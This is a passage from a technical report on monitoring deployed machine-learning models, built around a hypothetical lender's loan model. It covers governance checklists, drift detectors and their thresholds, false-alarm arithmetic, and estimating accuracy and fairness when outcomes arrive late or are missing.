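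Other instruments are more specific about what should prompt a review. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed record for AI tests, has spaces for the test's owner and for events that should make the owner reconsider the test, such as a shift in performance, a change in the system, or contamination, where test material has leaked into a model's training data. The Defense Department's rules on autonomous weapons are stricter. If a new version of an approved weapon differs substantially in its algorithms, targets or setting, it needs a new senior review before formal development and another before troops use it. Developers cannot proceed without these reviews, so they have a strong reason to complete the paperwork.

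The lender could make a similar rule for changes by its own staff. Its release software could block a retrained model, or a new cut-off score, until the version number on the card matched. This wouldn't help when a data supplier switches to monthly incomes or a new kind of borrower starts applying, because nobody at the lender releases anything. Staff would know to update the card only if they were measuring the incoming data.

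### Three lists of questions for after launch

CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* puts most of its post-launch questions under the heading "Use". Teams should set up procedures to watch for drift, misuse, changes in the operating context and deskilling, in which people lose the ability to do a task because the system does it for them. If a system behaves in unintended ways, teams should be able to deactivate it or return to an earlier version. They also have to plan for the system's retirement, including conditions that trigger it automatically, and for reporting near misses to a shared repository so that other projects can learn from them.

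In a companion form, CDAO's *responsibility flows questionnaire*, teams have to name the people who monitor for misuse, choose when to retrain the model, order a rollback and deactivate the system. They also have to say whether the person in charge of changes has the authority to order corrective action and can see all the system's inputs, outputs and metrics. CDAO limits these last questions to the development period, although the same authority is essential after launch.

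CDAO says the toolkit is voluntary, and its place in the department is now less certain. In a January strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, told CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with a drive for faster adoption. It also announced a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute, and listed test and evaluation among the areas where it wants to remove "blockers". The memorandum does not mention the toolkit, but its goal of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release leaves little time to work through the toolkit's optional questions.

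The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organisation, offers product teams a much shorter list in the post-deployment worksheet of its *Principles in Action Playbook*. The worksheet's 20 questions cover user trust, engagement and model performance, and include sources of evidence that engineers may overlook, such as complaints on Reddit and in app-store reviews. They also cover whether someone is responsible for monitoring the model, but not whether anyone can switch it off. A team can answer every question with yes or no, although one also requires an outline of how the team handles user concerns.

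NIST's playbook accompanies its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and *Manage* contains the part most relevant to live systems. It is the most thorough of the three on stopping a system. It recommends that organisations assign responsibility for bypassing or deactivating a system, review the thresholds for doing so, arrange a backup, keep evidence for later investigation and set criteria for bringing a repaired system back. It also recommends recording each change to the system and the reason for it. The text may soon change because NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards.

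| | Defense Department toolkit | Vector Institute worksheet | NIST playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Performance, drift, harm, misuse, users' skills | Product and fairness metrics; live data compared with training data | Performance, fairness, privacy, security, other impacts |
| How often | Continuously or on a regular schedule | Regularly | Regularly, at intervals the organisation sets |
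| Threshold | Team sets its own retirement conditions | Not covered | Organisation sets its own |
| Owner | Team names people for many separate tasks | Team confirms that someone is responsible | Organisation names those responsible |
| Power to stop the system | Team names who decides and sets a procedure | Not covered | Organisation assigns responsibility and sets a procedure |

None of the three gives a numerical threshold for a monitor. This is reasonable because they are meant for many kinds of system, and a limit that suits a loan model would be meaningless for a drone. But it lets a team answer every question without deciding what result would count as a problem.

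### The case for and against checklists

The best-known argument for checklists comes from *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), for which Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. Fairness work in the practitioners' companies often depended on individual advocates who pursued it without a formal process. A checklist could give these advocates an official reason to raise a concern and ask for time to deal with it, and could prompt a discussion that the team would otherwise not have. At the lender, a junior data scientist worried about the ten-point gap may find it easier to say "we have to answer question 12" than to tell a manager that the launch should wait.

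The practitioners also saw a danger that a checklist could reduce fairness to a procedure. A hurried team may answer yes to everything. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* similarly calls for regulation that puts substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance.

Teams also have to do a lot of work before they can use a general checklist. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio and colleagues studied 13 practitioners from seven organisations who adapted a fairness checklist to their own products. The adaptation helped people develop a shared vocabulary for fairness, but it created extra work and disagreement about who should own the process. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues say that responsible-AI tools more widely are often too abstract to apply or too focused on technical staff. Their remedy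 includes a table showing how much responsibility each person or group has at each stage of a system's life. They tried their approach on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The early results were favourable, but Kim and colleagues say the approach needs larger and longer trials.

These arguments are compatible. A checklist can start a useful conversation before launch, when the team is together and can still change its plans. It becomes less useful after launch because each answer describes only the day it was given. If the lender's team truthfully answers in March that it monitors fairness, that answer will still be on file in September, even if the analyst who did the monitoring left in May. Repeating the checklist every quarter would help keep the answers current, but the team would still be reporting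 on its own activity rather than on the model's decisions.

### Turning one question into a monitor

One of the Vector Institute's questions is "Are you regularly monitoring product metrics and fairness metrics?" The lender could truthfully answer yes if an analyst looked at a chart twice a year. To turn this question into a working monitor, the lender has to make six decisions.

| Decision | What the question specifies | The lender's choice |
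|---|---|---|
| Metric | "Product metrics and fairness metrics" | Selection-rate ratio of group B to group A |
| Data source | Nothing | Log of final loan decisions, matched to applicants' group records |
| Time window | "Regularly" | Each calendar quarter |
| Threshold | Nothing | A ratio below 0.80 |
| Owner | Nothing, though a separate question covers responsibility | Head of credit risk, with a named deputy |
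| Required action | Nothing | Find the cause within ten working days, or send all applications to human underwriters until someone does |

Since the metric does not require repayment records, the lender can calculate it as soon as the quarter ends. It does require each applicant's group, which many lenders do not know. The log should contain both the model's recommendations and the final decisions after any intervention by loan officers, so that an analyst can tell whether a change came from the model or the staff.

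The time window requires some arithmetic. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications a month, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and the true approval rates stay at their launch values of 60% and 51%. The true ratio is then still 0.85, but the measured ratio will vary by chance. On a logarithmic scale, its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is

√[(1 − a) ÷ (m × a) + (1 − b) ÷ (n × b)]

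where a and b are the approval rates for groups A and B, and m and n are their numbers of applications. For one month this gives about 0.075. The distance from 0.85 to 0.80 on the same scale is about 0.061, only 0.8 standard errors. The measured ratio would therefore fall below the threshold in about one month in five with nothing wrong.

A longer window reduces false alarms and makes a real fall easier to detect. The last column of the next table is for the case where group B's approval rate has dropped to 45%, which makes the true ratio 0.75.

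| Window | Applications from group B | Chance of a false alarm at a true ratio of 0.85 | Chance of an alert at a true ratio of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 200 | 21% | 78% |
| One quarter | 600 | 8% | 91% |
| One year | 2,400 | 0.3% | Over 99% |

The annual monitor is the most accurate, but a fault could affect applicants for a year before anyone heard about it. With the quarterly monitor, the lender can expect a false alarm about once every three years, which the head of credit risk can probably tolerate. However, after a fall to 45% at the start of a quarter, group B would lose about 36 approvals before the first alert. To catch sudden failures sooner, the lender could add a monthly check with a threshold of 0.70, which would raise a false alarm in less than one month in 100.

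The lender could defend a stricter threshold than 0.80, but with the same window, a threshold closer to 0.85 would produce more false alarms. The choice depends on how much harm a missed fall would do and how many alerts staff can investigate properly.

The action needs as much thought as the threshold. Human underwriters can take over 1,000 applications a month only if the lender has already trained enough of them, and they may have biases of their own. The head of credit risk should have written authority to suspend automated decisions, since the sales department will object.

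Of the other two instruments, CDAO's questions would lead the lender to name an owner, and NIST's would lead it to set up a way to stop the model. The lender would still have to choose the metric, the window and the threshold value itself.

The monitor covers only part of the original question. Tracking "product metrics" would require at least one more monitor, such as one for the share of approved borrowers who repay, with a different data source and a much longer wait. The monitor also covers fairness only partly, because it would not detect a growing gap in approval rates between the groups' repayers if overall approval rates stayed the same.

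### What governance platforms automate

Governance platforms are commercial products that keep records of an organization's AI systems in one place. A spreadsheet is enough for one model and one monitor, but a bank with hundreds of models needs to know what each one is for, who approved it and when the next review is due. The platforms typically automate three tasks. An inventory lists every AI system with its owner and level of risk. Evidence collection attaches model cards, test reports and other documents to the requirements they are supposed to meet. An approval workflow sends the system's file to the people who must sign it and can hold up a release until they do.

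Customers of Credo AI's platform register each use of AI and select "policy packs", which turn a law or standard into a list of requirements. They then supply evidence for each requirement. They can also connect the platform to their engineers' software so that test results arrive automatically. A fairness figure on the platform may describe last week's decisions or a test from before launch, depending on what the customer has connected and how often it sends data.

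IBM's watsonx.governance, released in 2023, also includes a monitoring component. Factsheets collect information about a model as it moves from development into use, and separate workflow software handles reviews and approvals. The monitoring component takes in records of live requests and the model's responses, calculates measures of fairness and drift, and raises an alert when a result crosses a threshold. It can also measure accuracy if the customer supplies the true outcomes. If the lender supplied the applicants' group records and a threshold, it could use a component like this to calculate its ratio and alert the head of credit risk.

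Automation makes missing documents easier to spot and harder to ignore. It is less effective at judging the content of completed ones, as the thousands of placeholder descriptions on Hugging Face suggest. An approval workflow can confirm that the head of credit risk has signed the lender's file, but it can check whether the fairness report covers the model version now in use only if someone has recorded the version for both the report and the deployed model.

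## Detecting changes in data and outputs

Staff can use a drift monitor to catch changes that start outside the lender. It compares recent data with reference data and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. Most drift monitors don't need repayment records, so they can raise an alarm within days or weeks of a change.

### What can change

Let X be everything the lender knows about an applicant. As in the fairness metrics, D is the model's decision and Y is whether the applicant would repay. Monitoring tools check for four kinds of change.

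| Check | What it looks for | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Missing, malformed or impossible values in X | The income field is blank for one applicant in ten |
| Input drift | A change in the distribution of X | More applicants are under 25 |
| Output drift | A change in the distribution of D | The approval rate falls |
| Concept drift | A change in the relation between X and Y | People with the same recorded income repay less often |

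Data-quality checks apply rules to individual values. For each input column, Azure Machine Learning can compute the share of values that are missing, have the wrong type or fall outside the range in the reference data, according to Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring*. These checks take little computation and identify the column with the problem. But they miss wrong values that look normal, such as a monthly income in a column of annual incomes, which is still a number and probably within the range.

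Output drift is often the easiest to measure because it involves a single column. The lender's model stays the same between releases, so if its decisions drift without a new release, its inputs must have changed. Inputs can also change without causing the decisions to drift, because the changes can cancel out or affect columns that the model barely uses. Naveed and colleagues also caution that output drift alone does not show that accuracy has fallen.

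Concept drift can occur without any visible change in the inputs or outputs. Suppose a large local employer is about to cut its workers' hours. Their payslips cover earlier months, so their applications look normal and the model approves as many as before, but more of the applicants default. In symbols, P(Y | X) has changed while P(X) and P(D) have not. Only repayment records can reveal the change. That is probably why only two of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed monitor concept drift, fewer than for any other property they counted. Input drift and output drift are among the properties that the sources monitor most.

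### How a drift monitor works

TensorFlow Data Validation (part of Google's machine-learning software), Evidently, Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor and Azure's monitoring service follow the same basic procedure. The user chooses reference data and a time window for the live data. The software then compares the two and applies a threshold.

According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, SageMaker Model Monitor calculates baseline statistics and constraints from the training data, then checks live data against them on a schedule. TensorFlow Data Validation drafts a schema, a list of rules for each column, from the training data. It infers only basic properties, so users are expected to review the draft. To look for changes in distribution, they can compare live data with training data, or each batch with the one before it. In Evidently, users choose the reference dataset and supply it along with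 a current one. According to Microsoft's *Monitor the performance of models deployed to production*, Azure's quickest set-up uses recent live data as the reference, although Microsoft recommends training data for monitoring inputs.

A reference that moves forward with time can hide lasting changes. If a supplier changes a code in July, comparing July with June may raise an alarm, but by August both months contain the new code and the alarm stops, even if nobody has fixed the problem. Slow changes may never raise an alarm. If approvals for one group fell by half a percentage point a month, each monthly comparison would look harmless, yet the group would have lost six points after a year. A fixed reference avoids both problems, but ordinary wage growth will eventually trigger an alarm, and someone then has to decide whether to replace the reference.

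The window has to contain enough data for a useful comparison. Azure's default window equals the interval between checks, so a weekly check covers a week of data. Microsoft recommends daily checks only for models with enough daily traffic, and warns users to keep the reference and live windows from overlapping. If they overlapped, the monitor would compare some records with themselves and understate a real change. With about 1,000 applications a month, the lender would do better with a monthly window than a daily one.

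The Evidently tool chooses a comparison method based on the column type and the amount of data. It uses significance tests when the reference dataset has 1,000 rows or fewer. These tests estimate how likely chance alone is to produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. For larger reference datasets, it uses distance metrics, which measure the size of the difference. The other tools offer some of the same methods but use different thresholds.

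| Tool | Usual reference data | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Evidently | Whatever the user supplies | Probability below 0.05 for tests; 0.1 or more for distances |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | Training data or the previous batch | User sets it; 0.3 by default in Google's BigQuery version |
| SageMaker Model Monitor | Training data | 0.1 |
| Azure | Recent live data in the quickest set-up | Azure supplies defaults; users can change them |

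The figures for Evidently come from Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift*, the BigQuery figure from Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function*, and the SageMaker figure from AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)*. A lender cannot compare these numbers directly, because 0.1 on one measure may be a much larger change than 0.1 on another. Nobody chose them with loans in mind, either. According to TensorFlow, finding the right threshold takes repeated experiment and knowledge of the field.

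If a result crosses the threshold, SageMaker records a violation in a report, and Azure by default emails the person who set up the monitor.

Amazon closed SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics*. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon plans no new features. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* describes the replacement, a set of open-source programs that use Evidently to calculate drift, so Evidently's methods and defaults now matter to many Amazon customers too.

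### Three measures of drift

The population stability index (PSI) is common in credit scoring. The analyst sorts values into bins, such as ten income bands, and compares each bin's share of the live data, a, with its share of the reference data, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

The sum runs over all the bins. If a bin has grown, both factors are positive, and if it has shrunk, both are negative, so every change adds to the index. By custom, a value below 0.1 means no significant change and a value above 0.2 means a large one. Evidently's default alarm level is 0.1.

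The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) test works on numerical columns without sorting them into bins. Let F(x) be the share of applicants whose income is at most x. The test finds the income at which this share differs most between the two datasets:

K-S gap = max |F(x, live) − F(x, reference)|

If 40% of applicants in the reference data earned at most $30,000, 46% do now, and no other income level gives a larger difference, the gap is 0.06. With n live records and m reference records, the test at the 5% level flags a gap larger than about

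1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

Evidently uses this test for numerical columns when the reference data are small. SageMaker applies its threshold of 0.1 to the gap itself, but users can choose a version that adjusts for small samples.

The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far each dataset lies from the average of the two. If p and q are a bin's shares of the reference and live data, and r is their average, then

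distance = √[½ Σ p × log₂(p ÷ r) + ½ Σ q × log₂(q ÷ r)]

The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the datasets have no bins in common. Evidently uses this distance for categorical columns in larger datasets, with a default threshold of 0.1. Microsoft's sample configuration for a credit-default model sets a threshold of 0.01 for numerical columns, though Microsoft tells users to adjust the settings. At the lender's volume, a threshold of 0.01 on the approval rate would raise an alarm by chance in about half of months.

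Each measure also has limitations. NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, a guide from the maker of another monitoring library, notes that the K-S test is insensitive to changes at the extremes of a distribution, and that the Jensen–Shannon distance does not distinguish very strong drift from extreme drift. The K-S test's limitation matters to a lender because its poorest applicants are at one of those extremes.

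### The lender's month seven

In the seventh month after launch, a supplier changes how it codes part-time income. Group B's approval rate falls from 51% to 45%, while group A's stays at 60%. The selection-rate ratio drops from 0.85 to 0.75, below the lender's minimum of 0.80.

Suppose the lender's only drift monitor tracks total approvals. Group B makes up a fifth of applicants, so its six-point fall lowers the total by only 1.2 points, from 58.2% to 57.0%. With two bins, approved and refused, the index is

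PSI = (0.570 − 0.582) × ln(0.570 ÷ 0.582) + (0.430 − 0.418) × ln(0.430 ÷ 0.418) ≈ 0.0006

The alarm level is 0.1, more than 150 times the index for month seven. With 1,000 live applications and 10,000 in the reference data, chance alone would produce an average index of about 0.0011, so month seven looks steadier than a typical month in which nothing has changed. Even if the model refused every applicant in group B, the overall approval rate would fall only to 48%, and the index would be about 0.04, still too low to trigger the alarm.

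Detecting the problem requires separating the groups, but that alone isn't enough. The index for group B is only about 0.014, and the group's approval rate would have to fall to about 35% before the index reached 0.1. The Jensen–Shannon distance for group B is about 0.05, half of Evidently's default threshold. A significance test doesn't help immediately either, because with only 200 applications from group B in the month, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. The lender's quarterly fairness monitor, which compares the groups directly, has a good chance of catching the problem, but not until the end of month nine.

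A monitor on the income data could respond sooner and might identify the cause, depending on how many applicants the new code affects. If the supplier's change alters the records of only one applicant in 20, the K-S gap cannot exceed 0.05, however wrong the altered incomes are. The lender has lost 12 approvals a month out of 1,000 applications, so the change might have affected as few as 12 people, for a gap of at most 0.012. To flag a change, a K-S test of one month's data against the launch data needs a gap of about 0.045, and SageMaker's default needs 0.1.

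The form of the change also matters:

- If the supplier uses a new category, such as "PT", a schema check can flag it as an unexpected value. SageMaker's default threshold for unknown text values is also 0.1, so a rare new code may not count as a violation.
- If the supplier leaves the income field blank, Evidently's drift tests will not react, because by default they drop empty values. Evidently AI recommends a separate test for the share of missing values.
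- If the supplier reports a lower but plausible number, most data-quality checks will accept it, and the lender has to rely on a comparison of distributions.

Monitoring only the most important input columns is common, but it could make the problem harder to find. Microsoft suggests it to users with many columns, to reduce cost and noise. Part-time income has no effect on most applicants' results, so it may rank low in importance overall even though it decides the result for some people in group B. The lender would do better to keep a separate monitor for applicants with part-time income. In the sources reviewed by Naveed and colleagues, this kind of subgroup monitoring received less attention than simple thresholds and comparisons of whole datasets.

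*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* gives the example of a home-loan model that becomes biased after the population of buyers changes, and describes a separate monitor for bias. A customer who sets up only the data-quality monitor does not get bias monitoring. In Amazon's replacement, users also have to calculate approval rates for each group and choose their own limit for the gap between groups.

### Alarms when nothing important has changed

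Drift monitors can also be far too sensitive. The K-S test flags smaller and smaller gaps as the amount of data grows.

| Records on each side | Smallest gap flagged at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.136 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 |

With a million records on each side, the test flags a gap of 0.002, such as a rise from 40.0% to 40.2% in the share of applicants earning at most $30,000. The test is working correctly, because chance would rarely produce even this small a gap in so much data, but no lender would change its model over such a small change. Evidently AI makes the same point about large datasets, which is a good reason for its software to switch from tests to distances. However, a distance threshold of 0.1 will not detect a fault that affects only a few people, no matter how much data the lender has.

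Repeated tests cause false alarms even when the data have not changed at all. Suppose a bank runs a test on each of 50 columns every day, at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

On average there would be 2.5 false alarms a day. An engineer who sees alarms on 92% of days will soon stop reading them. Real columns are rarely independent (income and loan size tend to move together, for example), so the false alarms would fall on fewer days, but the daily average would be the same.

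The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Each of the 50 tests then uses a level of 0.1%, and a false alarm occurs on about 5% of days. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. For one month of the lender's applications, the smallest gap that the K-S test flags would rise from about 0.045 to 0.065.

Another remedy is to raise an alarm only when many columns drift together. By default, Evidently reports drift in a whole dataset when half of its columns drift. This prevents nearly all false alarms caused by chance, but it also misses a real fault in a single column, such as the lender's income data. Amazon's sample programs use lower thresholds. One sends an alert when more than 30% of columns drift, and another when more than 5% do or when any column the user has marked as critical drifts. With 50 columns tested independently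 at the 5% level, the 5% rule would produce a false alert on about 46% of days. The critical-column option is more useful to the lender, but only if someone thinks of part-time income beforehand.

Small samples are a particular problem for the PSI. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public dataset about adults' incomes. Each day's records were drawn at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. Singh calculated the PSI with ten bins, set the alarm level at 0.2, and averaged the figures over five runs.

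| Records per day | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 | Days with a K-S alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Sampling noise explains the PSI results. With k bins and samples of n and m records, chance alone produces an average index of about (k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m). For ten bins and 50 live records, this is at least 0.18 per column, which is close to the alarm level, and any of the dataset's 14 columns can cross it. The lender receives about 33 applications a day, so a daily monitor with these settings would raise an alarm almost every day, while a monthly one would stay quiet.

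The K-S results are harder to interpret. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should produce an alarm on about half of all days, far more than Singh reports. Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. The software may have corrected both sets. One of Singh's libraries, Alibi Detect, uses a correction of this kind to combine the results for separate columns, according to Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov*. The study is good evidence about the PSI in small samples, but not about the benefit of the correction.

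Singh's random samples are also steadier than real applications, which vary with the seasons, advertising campaigns and the economy. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested detectors on two real data streams. When the researchers set thresholds on shuffled records and then ran the detectors on records in their natural order, the false-alarm rate was between 68% and 99%. Many of these alarms reflected real changes in the data, but not the faults the researchers were trying to detect. Setting thresholds on data in its natural order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed nearly all the faults. The lender could test its monitor on records from earlier months in their original order before using it, and would probably have to accept some false alarms to have a useful chance of detecting a fault.

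### Whether drift predicts lost accuracy

People usually monitor drift because they expect it to make a model less accurate. In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022), researchers artificially changed datasets, altering either the inputs alone or the relation between inputs and outcomes. Both kinds of change lowered accuracy for nearly every model and dataset, and combining them lowered it further.

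Natural drift seems to do less damage. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026) describes another 2026 study, on which Hinder also worked, that found only marginal increases in error on the real datasets it examined. Concept drift was clearly more harmful than input drift in artificial data, but not in the real datasets. These findings suggest that many alarms in practice will have little to do with accuracy. They don't justify a lender ignoring drift, since a few datasets cannot represent every kind of fault.

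Vaquet and Hinder then tested whether acting on alarms helps. They generated 2,000 artificial data streams of 1,000 records each, with one sudden concept drift near the middle, and used three types of model that kept learning as new records arrived. When one of three drift detectors raised an alarm, the software reset the model, which had to learn again from new data. For comparison, some models had no detector, and others had one that always gave the correct time of the change.

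Resetting helped when the drift was severe, for example when it reversed the correct answers. When the drift was mild, models that were reset after a correct alarm made more errors than models that kept learning. More false alarms went with more errors in 26 of the 36 combinations of data, model and detector, and with fewer errors in only two. Each reset discards everything the model has learned, much of which may still be valid. The lender's model does not learn continuously, and an analyst would presumably investigate before anyone retrained it, so these results apply most directly to companies that retrain automatically after an alarm.

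Newer detectors are designed to respond only to harmful changes, meaning those that reduce a model's accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested several on pre-trained models for tabular data, using both harmful and harmless shifts. Only one detector, CALD, reliably caught harmful shifts on most datasets and also raised no alarm for harmless shifts on most. It still gave false alarms for some harmless shifts, including in banking and diabetes data. The researchers regard this as the realistic limit for a monitor that checks inputs without knowing the true outcomes.

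Overall accuracy is also an incomplete measure of harm. If all 12 people who lost approvals in month seven would have repaid, the accuracy of the lender's model would fall by only 1.2 percentage points. A study that counted drift as harmful only when accuracy fell substantially would class this change as harmless, even though it pushed the selection-rate ratio below the lender's limit.

With outcome data, a monitor can measure the model's errors directly. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) introduces TRIPODD, a method that looks for changes in a model's error and relates them to particular inputs, which would help an analyst find the faulty column. *What Changed?* (2026) describes a monitor that separates changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In tests on artificial data, it detected every change and raised no false alarms, but each detection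 took 500 to 1,650 records. A faster method needed only 34 to 51 records when the drift was strong. The lender approves about 570 applicants a month, so the slower monitor would need roughly one to three months of loans, plus the time those borrowers take to repay or default.

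## Measuring accuracy and fairness when outcomes or group data are missing

A drift monitor can show the lender that its applicants or decisions have changed. The lender can learn whether the decisions have become worse only by comparing them with what borrowers later did, and much of that evidence becomes available late or not at all.

### Late and missing outcomes

Card companies learn about most fraud within days or weeks, when customers report charges they did not make, while hospitals may wait months or years for a patient's outcome (Solozobov, 2026, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*). The first outcomes to arrive are also unrepresentative. A borrower can default in the third month, but almost nobody has repaid a five-year loan by then. A lender that counts only finished loans will therefore overestimate the default rate, and one that counts every loan still running as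 a success will underestimate it. Lenders often use an earlier outcome instead, such as whether a borrower falls 90 days behind in the first year, which shortens the wait but misses later defaults.

However long the lender waits, it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. In month seven it approves 90 of group B's 200 applicants. If 82.4% of those approved repay, as at launch, that makes 74 repayers. Any number of the 110 refused applicants might also have repaid, so the approval rate among group B's would-be repayers could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. The lender therefore cannot calculate equal opportunity or equalised odds from its live records, but it can calculate predictive parity, which concerns only approved borrowers.

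The usual remedy is to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, which credit analysts call reject inference. In the simplest version, the analyst assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with similar records. This assumption fails if loan officers refused people for reasons that the records omit. There may also be few approved applicants who resemble the people far below the cut-off. The lender could also buy data on whether refused applicants repaid loans from other companies, but those loans had different terms, and some of the applicants never got one.

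Approving a random sample of the people the model would refuse gives better evidence. At launch, 2,820 of the 4,180 refused applicants (67%) would have defaulted. If the lender approved 20 such people a month for a year, it would make 240 loans and could expect about 160 defaults. It would then know the repayment rate among refused applicants to within about six percentage points. But it would also have lent to many people it expected to default, and defaulting would damage their credit records.

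Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If the lender offers smaller payments to borrowers with low scores and this prevents defaults, the model looks too pessimistic. Charging those borrowers more interest can have the opposite effect by causing the defaults that the model predicted. In hospitals, doctors treat the patients whom a model flags, and a later model trained on the results could learn that such patients are at low risk. Staff can record each intervention so that analysts can compare similar people who did and did not receive it. The comparison is most reliable when the intervention was assigned at random, but a hospital can rarely justify withholding treatment to test a model.

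### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many models produce a probability along with each decision. NannyML's *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)*, a manual page for the company's open-source library, explains how to estimate accuracy from these probabilities without outcomes. If a model gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying and predicts repayment, the prediction has a 90% chance of being right. If it gives a 30% chance and predicts default, that prediction has a 70% chance of being right. The average of these chances is the expected accuracy.

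| Predicted chance of repaying | Prediction | Chance of being right | Chance of being right after a hidden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Repay | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | Repay | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | Repay | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | Default | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.675 |

The last column shows the method's main weakness. If concept drift lowers the first applicant's true chance of repayment from 0.9 to 0.6 while the application looks the same, expected accuracy falls to 0.675. The model still outputs 0.9, so the estimate stays at 0.75.

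The lender can also use these probabilities to estimate other metrics. If it approves everyone predicted to repay, the expected number of repayers is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3 among the first three applicants, who are approved, and 0.3 for the fourth, who is refused. The lender therefore approves an estimated 2.3 ÷ 2.6 = 88% of repayers. By calculating this share for each group, it could estimate equal opportunity, which it cannot calculate from live repayment records.

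All of this depends on the model being calibrated, which means, for example, that 90% of the people to whom it gives a probability of 0.9 do repay. Developers usually care more about correct predictions than accurate probabilities, so many models are badly calibrated. NannyML's software can correct this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that converts the model's scores into the frequencies seen in reference data. It first tests the correction on three different splits of the reference data and applies it only if it makes the probabilities more accurate. The reference data must not be the model's training data, which would bias the correction.

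Even for a calibrated model, estimating accuracy from average confidence requires three other conditions. The live data must not include kinds of cases that were absent from the training data, such as middle-aged people when the model was trained on young ones. There must be no concept drift. The sample must also be large enough, since even a model that guesses at random can score 65% on 100 records. When these conditions hold, the method has theoretical support. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* shows that average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy under certain general assumptions. When the conditions fail, the estimate can be badly wrong without any warning. For a model that predicts "yes" whenever the probability exceeds 50%, the estimate cannot fall below 50%, however bad the model has become.

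The lender has repayment records only for approved borrowers, so it cannot check whether the model's probabilities are calibrated for refused applicants. A model can also be calibrated overall but not within each group. If its probabilities are too low for group B's repayers, the estimate of equal opportunity will be wrong for the group the lender is most worried about.

### How accurate the estimates are

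*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) tested CBPE and several other methods on US census data. The researchers trained models on data from 2015, used 2016 as reference data, and estimated the models' performance in 2017 and 2018. The tasks included predicting people's incomes and whether they had a job. After dropping unsuitable cases, the researchers had 959 combinations of model and dataset and more than 36,000 batches of 2,000 records each. They could check every estimate because the true outcomes were available.

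The next table gives the average error, measured in standard errors for a batch of 2,000 records. The F1 score combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of true cases the model finds.

| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing has changed | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

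Importance weighting calculates accuracy on old records, giving more weight to those that resemble current ones. PAPE, the researchers' own method, uses similar weights to recalibrate the model's probabilities. If applicants under 25 became twice as common, for example, each earlier applicant under 25 would count about twice in the calibration. Chance variation alone would produce an error of about 0.8, so the three estimators leave little room for improvement on these data. They were most useful for larger changes in performance, because assuming no change was accurate enough when performance had barely changed.

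Three of the four researchers worked for NannyML, which has an interest in the result. Soda, a data-quality company, has since bought NannyML and says it will keep maintaining the open-source project. The test was large and its data are public, but four years of ordinary census data probably contain few sudden changes. The researchers also say PAPE does not work under concept drift.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for image models across 6,572 test settings. Estimates based on uncorrected confidence were too optimistic. A single correction for all classes was inadequate when some classes were rare, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. A lender whose borrowers seldom default would have the same imbalance between classes. Correcting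 each class separately and combining several measures of confidence reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks compared with earlier methods.

The estimators do worse when the data are faulty. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested estimators on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. In one scenario, less active customers became more common. In another, a failed join between two database tables set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero, although their behaviour had not changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

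| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
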